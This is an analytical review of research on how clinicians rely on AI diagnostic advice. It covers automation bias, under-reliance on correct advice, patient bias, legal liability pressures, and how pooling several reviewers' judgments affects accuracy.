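The average understates the loss on the cases with bad advice, because three of the six cases came with unaltered advice. If the physicians lost nothing on those three, they lost about 28 points on the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the physicians who ignored it were unaffected, those who read the bad advice lost around 40 points on those cases. Some of that loss came from not having good advice, since the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations.

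The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians can still accept wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not be used to measure whether it helped.

### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Doctors eventually see whether their patients recover, and might work out from this that the AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

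The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50 (70 minus 20), but the physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' choices helped hide the error. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group would recover, compared with about 48% of the second, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who noticed only which patients recovered would conclude that the AI was right. She had to compare treated patients across the two groups to find the mistake.

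But that can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the physicians' choices could no longer produce different recovery rates in the two groups. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the useless drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

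These ratings are close to those for the drug that worked. The physicians may have judged the ineffective drug mainly by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. In the "highly sensitive" group, they left only six or seven of 30 patients untreated on average, so they had few untreated patients for comparison.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and doctors usually have good reason to trust an established classification. This is a reasonable defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, physicians who said they found the AI unreliable were not clearly less influenced by the labels, so asking doctors whether they trust an AI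 may be a poor way to find out who relies on it.

A clinician's own earlier judgement may also be evidence against the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test.

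In 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their answer across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other 38, which gives the study's headline rate of 7% of all assessments. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties.

The 7% rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it does not mean that experts reject 93% of wrong advice. If the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 120 assessments, then experts abandoned a correct answer in 38 of 120, or 32%. On the other hand, some experts may have changed their answers without the AI's influence. People's estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

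Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. On a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, the experts averaged 0.51. They could partly tell good advice from bad. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Overall, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth, even though more estimates crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one.

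For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They abandoned a right answer in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the time limit. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, that difference could be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI overall when hurried, since their average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

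### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation between estimates comes from whether researchers subtract the errors clinicians make without AI. With AI, the Nottingham readers typically missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had not marked. They missed 29% of the same cancers when reading alone, so the AI accounts for at most about 32 percentage points. Some researchers would count the whole 61% as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee breast radiologists, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake without help.

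In these experiments, researchers usually plant errors in 25% to 50% of cases so that they have enough errors to analyse. Clinicians who notice several mistakes may start checking more carefully, so they might accept a larger share of wrong advice from an AI that errs only once a month. Total harm could still be lower with the more accurate AI. For example, if an AI is wrong in 30% of cases and clinicians follow a third of its wrong advice, 10% of all decisions go wrong in this way. If it is wrong in 2% of cases and they follow three quarters of its wrong advice, the figure is 1.5%. None of these experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how strongly clinicians respond to it.

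Some wrong advice is also harder to check. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis for each, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. On one X-ray, accuracy stayed fairly high even when the advice was wrong. On two others, accuracy was much lower when the advice was wrong. The abnormalities in those two were behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often overlook them. The one-category shifts in Milan were also hard to spot, because the researchers had chosen them to be plausible. An unmarked cancer may be even harder to spot, since a false alarm at least directs the reader to a place she can examine.

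Finally, studies differ in how credible they make the AI seem. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Gaube and colleagues told participants that their adviser performed as well as experts in the field. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell physicians whether their AI had been tested, and suspect that the physicians assumed it had. A clinician who has used a system for a year would have her own experience with it, which might make her trust it more or less.

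### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Most of the experiments above can't settle this, because they compare wrong AI advice with right AI advice or no advice, rather than with wrong advice from a colleague. According to The Hospitalist, Jabbour's participants also saw one vignette with a consultation by a hypothetical colleague, but a fair test needs identical advice, labelled in one case as coming from an AI and in the other from a colleague.

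Gaube and colleagues gave right and wrong advice about chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist.

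Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy among the radiologists or the other physicians. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were not noticeably better at rejecting it. Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% accepted neither, which leaves 44.2% who accepted one, so radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice overall. The same calculation gives about 62% for the other physicians.

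There is only weak evidence that the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses, whom Gaube and colleagues describe as susceptible, are a distinct, gullible group. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would accept neither, which is close to what happened. The scoring was also generous, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer even if her own alternative was wrong.

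The results support the objection, although the study could have missed a small effect of the label because each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses. Similar experiments that Vinas and colleagues ran earlier, in 2025, also support the objection. They tested members of the public without presenting the classification as AI-based, and those participants also trusted false labels over the recoveries they saw.

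Some evidence suggests that the source of advice matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, and they were most accurate when it was labeled as AI advice and came with marks on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not measure whether an AI label also makes wrong advice more persuasive.

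Another problem with the term automation bias is that it implies the clinician did not check the evidence. Most of these experiments record the final answer, which could be wrong because the doctor never looked at the X-ray properly or because the doctor looked carefully and found the AI's case convincing. The eye-tracking in Nottingham is the most direct evidence here that readers search less, and it found a slight change.

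Much of what researchers call automation bias is probably a general tendency to follow plausible advice. If so, warning clinicians about AI will not remove it, and a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's opinion may be misled in the same way.

Bad advice from an AI can still do more damage than bad advice from a colleague, because it reaches more clinicians. A doctor who overdiagnoses pneumonia in the elderly misleads the few colleagues who consult her, while a model with the same fault would bias every clinician who uses it towards the same mistake.

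### What a vignette leaves out

Doctors may check AI advice more carefully with a real patient in front of them than in these experiments. Participants usually have a short case description, some images and the AI's advice. On a ward, they could examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. The pathology experts received no clinical information about the patients whose tissue images they assessed. Gaube and colleagues told their participants to expect eight cases to take 10 to 15 minutes and offered them entry in a raffle as a reward.

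Other features of clinical practice could make these errors worse. Clinicians are often short of time, and in an editorial on Jabbour's experiment, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues warned that this would probably compound the errors. Cancer is also far rarer in screening than in experiments. Half the mammograms in the Milan experiment showed cancer, whereas standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women in a Swedish trial cited by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Readers who expect cancer in half of cases are likely to search differently from readers who have found none in the last hundred women.

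Pesapane's team take their figures to show that wrong AI advice can sway radiologists, not to estimate how often it does so in screening. Sánchez similarly judges that the evidence of harm in the wider literature comes from single studies or weak study designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Results from real screening programmes differ somewhat from those of the experiments, at least for false alarms. In Warren and colleagues' study, pairs of readers overruled about three quarters of the AI's false alarms that reached them. Unlike most participants in the experiments, these readers had a colleague to consult and often had earlier mammograms. The quarter they let stand is not a rate of automation bias, because they might have recalled some of those women without any AI. To measure the AI's influence, researchers would need to know what the readers thought before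 they saw its output.

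## When do clinicians reject AI advice that is right, and does it depend on the patient?

Researchers who record a clinician's judgement before she sees the AI's output can measure under-reliance (rejecting or discounting right advice) as well as automation bias. They take the cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and count how often she kept her wrong answer:

under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept / cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right

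Clinicians kept 90% of these wrong answers in one recent experiment and 49% in another. There is far less evidence on whether the rate depends on who the patient is.

### Skin lesions and eardrums

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After rating each image, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

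Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary-care physicians and medical students in Sweden. For each photograph, participants chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions from a fictitious AI, 18 of which were correct.

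| | Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | Physicians and students (Hedman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, AI right: stayed wrong | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 746 of 1,530 (49%) |
| First right, AI wrong: became wrong | 82 of 569 (14%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |
| First right, AI right: became wrong | 6 of 2,853 (0.2%) | 284 of 3,132 (9%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although they would have reached 79% by copying the AI. In 1,953 ratings, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 71% of these, but the dermatologists' final answers were right in only 32%.

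The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat less willing to follow the AI than they were. Ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong whatever the lesion, so a dermatologist who lowered the rating of a benign mole from 75 to 55 after seeing the AI's advice was still marked wrong. But their average weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the AI's estimate, was only about 0.1, so they can't have moved much.

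Part of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from their design. The dermatologists' first rating was still on the slider, so keeping it took no effort. Participants in the ear study judged each photograph again from scratch, and 9% of their right answers became wrong even though the AI had agreed with them. Some of their wrong answers probably became right by chance too, so the AI may have persuaded them less often than the 49% suggests.

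The dermatologists' reluctance also protected them when the AI was wrong. They abandoned only 14% of their right answers, compared with 54% in the ear study. However, the three photographs with wrong suggestions in the ear study were hard. Participants got them right only 41% of the time without AI, so they had less reason to keep their own answers.

Other researchers report lower rates because they divide by all the right advice, including advice that matched what the clinician already thought. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* that 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, rejected 16.5% of right recommendations. The figure falls to about 13% if we exclude responses that timed out, which the researchers counted as rejections. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and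 Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded right advice in nearly 16% of cases. If we also divide by all the right advice, the dermatologists' rate falls from 90% to 30%, and the ear study's from 49% to 22%.

### How much weight radiologists give the AI

Clinicians who discount AI advice are making a mistake only if it deserves more weight than they give it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI's estimate. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants when judged against a reference standard from five experienced chest radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the participants' average accuracy, although it did reduce the average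 gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two opinions. The model uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. It also uses the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more often that AI result occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, a perfectly rational radiologist multiplies her own odds by that number. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and the model gives each part a weight:

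log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.88, where 1 is full weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts a patient's risk of disease at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the AI then gives a result that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. With full weights, her odds would become 6 to 9, or a risk of 40%, but with the estimated weights she ends at about 19%.

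A radiologist should give the AI's opinion less than full weight when it overlaps with her own, as it often does here because both are based on the same X-ray. If both opinions rest on the same faint shadow, she shouldn't count it twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also made this mistake, since the best-fitting model had them treating the AI's opinion as separate evidence. This helps explain why the average didn't improve. The AI's estimates helped when they strongly indicated that a disease was absent, but did harm when they were uncertain. In a model that correctly accounted for the overlap, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.53, which was still too little, but that model fitted the data less well.

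As with any standard set by a panel, a participant who correctly followed the AI when the panel was wrong would have been marked wrong. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives the basic finding some support. It compared a separate experiment with these radiologists' data, and participants in both gave AI advice too little weight.

Clinicians' reluctance to accept AI advice can fade in a working hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of 117,063 scans from before and after the introduction of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The diagnoses came from the radiologists' own reports, so the records don't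 show how many of the rejected flags were real clots.

### Does experience predict who benefits?

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which doctors would make good use of AI, using 140 radiologists from Agarwal's experiment and 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured each radiologist's average error on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, these errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. When the task was simply to judge whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a worsening of 8.9.

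Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists gained from AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own did not reliably gain more either. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases has usually been a bit unlucky, and will tend to do better on a second reading with or without AI. Yu and colleagues therefore measured skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false relationship between lower accuracy and larger gains.

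Other studies find that experience matters, but they disagree about how. In the ear study, medical students kept about 52% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. The most experienced physicians, with at least 11 years' experience, kept the smallest share, about 40%. (These percentages come from the ratios of kept to corrected answers that Hedman and colleagues give for each group.) But on the three photographs with wrong AI suggestions, these physicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, a slightly bigger drop than in any other group, so Hedman and colleagues seem too generous in describing them as not misled by wrong suggestions.

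Experienced dermatologists, by contrast, relied on the AI slightly less than their junior colleagues. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, otology professors also relied on AI less than residents did. They accepted its diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily under-reliance, because an expert who disagrees with the AI is more likely to be right than a junior colleague who does. But when professors rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, so even they would probably have done better to accept it more often. Junior residents were right in 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it.

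I think seniority is probably a poor guide, and how accurately doctors judge their own ability may be a better one. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI.

### Does a bias about patients survive the AI's help?

Under-reliance on AI could preserve a clinician's bias about patients even if the AI is free of it. For example, two patients might have the same symptoms and the same AI result, which is again six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Without the AI result, their doctor would put one patient's risk at 30% but, because of a bias, the other's at 10%. With the weights from Agarwal's experiment, she ends at about 43% for one and 19% for the other. If she orders another test whenever the risk is above 25%, only the first patient gets it. If she had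 given the AI's evidence full weight, she would have reached 72% and 40% and tested both. The weights come from radiologists reading X-rays, so this example only illustrates how a bias could persist and doesn't estimate how often that happens.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, looked for such a bias in 50 American physicians. Each watched a video of an actor describing unusual tiredness and shortness of breath after a walk, and received ECG (heart tracing) results. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors using the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer they got help from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and could change their answer. For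 two questions the help was a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat freely with the model.

With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues conclude that the help improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. However, the difference in accuracy between the patients remained, at 16 percentage points before the help and 15 after.

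The direction of the difference was also unexpected, since physicians did better with the Black woman. An earlier study of peer networks, which used the same videos, had found a bias in physicians' answers that exchanging views could reduce. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians in their study may have taken more care because a researcher was watching over a video call, or that this kind of bias does not appear consistently.

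Physicians may have relied on the AI more for the Black woman than for the white man, even though their accuracy improved about equally for both. Each group of physicians gave about 100 answers. For the white man, about 53 were wrong at first and the net improvement was about 18, so physicians fixed roughly a third of their errors. For the Black woman, about 37 were wrong and the improvement was almost the same, so they fixed nearly half. With so few answers, that gap could easily be chance. The comparison also assumes that GPT-4's advice was right whenever a physician was wrong, which can't be confirmed from the published averages.

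The trial could detect a large change in the gap between the two patients but could easily miss a modest one. It also can't separate race from sex, because no physician saw a Black man or a white woman, or separate either from the individual actor's manner. Detecting a bias that appears only in some illnesses would require more than one case. Nor can the trial show what happens when the AI and the physician share a bias, because the physicians never received biased advice. The prepared responses were the same for both patients, and repeated checks found that GPT-4's suggestions did not change with the patient's stated race or sex.

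There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians override AI more for some groups of patients. The closest comes from heart ultrasound scans in a trial called PROTEUS. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* reports that cardiologists and the AI agreed about equally often for men and women and for patients of different ages, but less often for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. The similar rates by sex and age are mildly reassuring, but they don't show who was right when cardiologists and the AI disagreed. The rates could be the same even if cardiologists rejected mostly wrong advice about men and mostly right advice about women.

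For patients in each group, a proper test would record the clinician's first opinion, the AI's advice, the final decision and a later result that establishes the correct answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between under-reliance rates of 50% and 60%, researchers would need about 385 cases per group in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Such cases made up 28% of judgements in the ear study, so a similar study would need about 1,400 judgements per group. If they made up 1% of judgements, as they might in routine practice, the number would be about 38,000. Hospital records as extensive as those used by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues might be large enough, and theirs include patients' race and sex, but most hospitals do not record what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's result.

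### Lawsuits and the pressure to agree

Clinicians may also worry about how a rejected AI warning would look in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a report for Axios, describes experiments on this by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. In their 2025 experiment, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage, or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's finding varied. These are the shares of jurors who sided with the patient's lawyers, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives them:

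| | AI also missed it | AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 34.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 56.4% | 78.7% |

The error rate in the middle column is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's view that hearing such figures made jurors "more radiologist friendly". The jurors may have realised that even a good system misses some bleeds.

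In the cases where the AI flagged the problem, it was right, so the jurors were penalising a real error. But a radiologist has to decide before she knows which flags are right, and accepting them is safer for her, whatever she thinks of the AI. If she dismisses a false alarm, the patient is unharmed and has no reason to sue, but if she dismisses a true one, she may face a jury that knows the AI flagged the problem. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which mostly burdens people other than her.

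A hypothetical radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits orders another scan when she puts the risk of a missed bleed above 2% on an image that the AI has cleared. If the chance of losing in court rises from 50.0% to 72.9% when the AI has flagged the image, and nothing else changes, she should now order the scan at about 1.4%. This is on top of any evidence the flag provides, which her risk estimate already includes. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein worries that doctors will order follow-up scans and examinations defensively, which adds to costs and to patients' anxiety.

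The legal pressure is mainly to accept the AI's alarms, and less to agree with its all-clears. Jurors were not significantly more lenient towards a radiologist who missed a problem when the AI had also missed it than when there was no AI. Agreeing with an all-clear therefore offers little protection unless jurors learn how rarely the AI's all-clears are wrong. The hospital data on lung clots fit this pattern. Over time, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive findings but kept diagnosing clots in 2% to 3% of the scans it had cleared. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention liability as one possible reason, along with learning and automation bias, but their data cannot separate the three.

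Fear of liability, which Agarwal and colleagues considered as a possible explanation, did not fit how their radiologists used the AI. A radiologist afraid of missing a disease might raise her estimate of its probability when the AI's estimate is high but never lower it when the AI's is low. The radiologists in the study did lower their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability of disease. However, they were reading old cases for an experiment, and no patient could sue them.

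Mock trials are also only a rough guide to real ones. Participants received fewer details than a real jury would, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents on how AI changes a radiologist's liability. The direction of the effect is plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be in real trials.

The order of work also seems to matter to jurors. In a later experiment, published in March 2026, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. In one version, she read the scan once, with the AI's finding in front of her. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. A doctor who can show that she formed her own view first may therefore find it legally safer to disagree with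 the AI, but many radiologists don't have time for a second reading.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Their effect would depend on the wording. A law that protected doctors who followed bad advice but not those who rejected good advice would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

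## When do several reviewers judge better than one?

Several reviewers judge better than one if each is reasonably accurate and they make different mistakes. Clinicians who have all seen the same AI output may meet neither condition, because wrong advice makes each of them less accurate and pushes them towards the same wrong answer. The value of another opinion therefore depends on what the reviewer saw before giving it.

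### The error of an average

Suppose n clinicians each estimate a patient's risk and the hospital uses their average. A common measure of how far off that average will be is its expected squared error, which is the squared distance from the truth, averaged over many patients. If the clinicians are equally skilled, it is:

expected squared error = b² + s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

- b is the shared bias, the amount by which the clinicians' estimates are too high or too low on average.
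- s² is the variance of one clinician's errors around that bias. Its square root, s, is the typical size of the scatter.
- r is the correlation between two clinicians' errors around the bias. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

With one clinician, the term in square brackets equals 1 and the error is b² + s². As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, so the error falls towards b² + s²r but never below it.

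Both b and r describe errors that clinicians share, but b is the same for every patient, while r reflects errors that vary in direction from patient to patient. If doctors generally underestimate heart risk in women, that error is part of b when they assess women. An AI system might overestimate one patient's risk and underestimate another's. If its errors cancel out over a year, they add nothing to b, but they still raise r because everyone who consults the system is wrong about the same patients.

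The table shows three imaginary hospitals where one clinician's estimate is typically off by 6 percentage points (the square root of the expected squared error). In the first, the errors are independent and unbiased. In the second, they are unbiased but r is 0.5. In the third, the scatter is independent, but every clinician has a bias of 5 points.

| Clinicians averaged | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Shared bias |
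|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Clinicians at these hospitals would score the same on tests of individual accuracy, but a second opinion helps far more in the first hospital than in the third. In the second hospital, even an unlimited number of clinicians would do no better than two independent ones.

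Averaging is fairly safe. Since r can't be more than 1, the expected squared error of the average is never larger than that of a typical member of the group. A group that votes, however, can be wrong more often than its typical member.

### Majority votes

If three reviewers are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

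probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's advice was right. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. When the advice was wrong, each was right 45.5% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 43% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time after wrong advice, and a majority of three would be right about 10% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the individual reviewers lean towards, so it raises accuracy when each reviewer is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time.

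Extra readers can raise overall accuracy while lowering it in the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30% of cases and, as in the experiment, the inexperienced readers are right 79.7% of the time when it is right. One reader would be right in about 62% of all cases and a majority of three in about 66%. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would think the extra readers were helping, although they had halved accuracy in the cases where the AI was wrong.

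These calculations assume that radiologists make mistakes independently of one another, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In practice, their mistakes are correlated. If all three always gave the same answer, the majority would be right only as often as one radiologist, so correlation lowers the 92% towards 82.3% and raises the 43% towards 45.5%.

The calculations also assume every mammogram is equally hard. If readers were right 90% of the time on half the cases and 1% of the time on the rest, their average would still be 45.5%, but a majority of three would be right in about 49% of cases. The 43% is therefore not a prediction. After wrong advice, a vote might do slightly better or worse than one reader, but it would be unlikely to correct many of the errors.

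### Recall if either says so, or only if both do

When two readers disagree, there is no majority, so a service with two readers needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 have cancer. Each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
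| One reader decides | 80% | 95% | 40 | 498 |
| Recall if either of two says so | 96% | 90.25% | 48 | 970 |
| Recall only if both say so | 64% | 99.75% | 32 | 25 |
| Recall if at least two of three say so | 89.6% | 99.3% | 45 | 72 |

Either rule for combining two readers' judgments trades missed cancers against false alarms, much like moving a threshold. Recalling a woman when either reader is worried finds eight more cancers than one reader would, but nearly doubles the false alarms. Recalling her only when both are worried almost eliminates false alarms, but misses eight more cancers than one reader would. With three readers, recalling her when at least two are worried finds more cancers than a single reader would and raises fewer false alarms.

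Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent assessments of real mammograms. They tried majority votes and quorum rules, under which a woman is recalled if at least a set number of radiologists favor it. All the rules they tested led to more cancers found and fewer false alarms than single radiologists achieved.

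If the readers' errors were correlated, the "either" rule would find fewer than the 48 cancers shown in the table, because the second reader would miss many of the same ones as the first, and the "both" rule would find more than 32. If the AI leaves a tumour unmarked and neither reader notices it, no rule for combining their verdicts will find it.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors who work alone

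Pooling also helps when doctors have many possible diagnoses to choose from. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve cases written by other users. The 2,069 users worked alone and ranked the diagnoses they thought possible. The researchers then combined the lists, giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place.

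Individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Adding a second person therefore produced more than half the gain of adding eight. Similarly, in the formula for averages, two reviewers achieve 56% of the reduction in squared error that nine would, whatever the values of b and r.

Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when Barnett and colleagues took one diagnosis from each person and allowed the group only one answer. The groups' advantage therefore did not come only from having more guesses than a doctor working alone, who might list just one diagnosis. On 166 cases in the specialists' own fields, pairs of doctors or students from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the specialists. However, nearly 80% of the users were trainees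 or students, and the cases came from a teaching platform, so the gain for ordinary patients might be different.

It is harder for a group to beat its best member. A 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. Groups did better than their best doctor only if the members were similarly accurate. For example, if three independent doctors are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, their majority is right about 86% of the time. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 79% of the time, and the patient would be better off with the first doctor alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine.

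A hospital can rely on its best diagnostician only if it knows who that is. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to choose, by confidence and by seniority, and compared them with taking a group's most common diagnosis. They used diagnoses from 260 British general practitioners (GPs) who had worked through nine written cases, and from 30 others who had questioned actors playing 12 patients. A computer sorted the GPs into virtual groups of three to nine. Taking the most common diagnosis improved accuracy the most. Following the most confident GP improved it only a little, and following the most senior GP generally reduced it.

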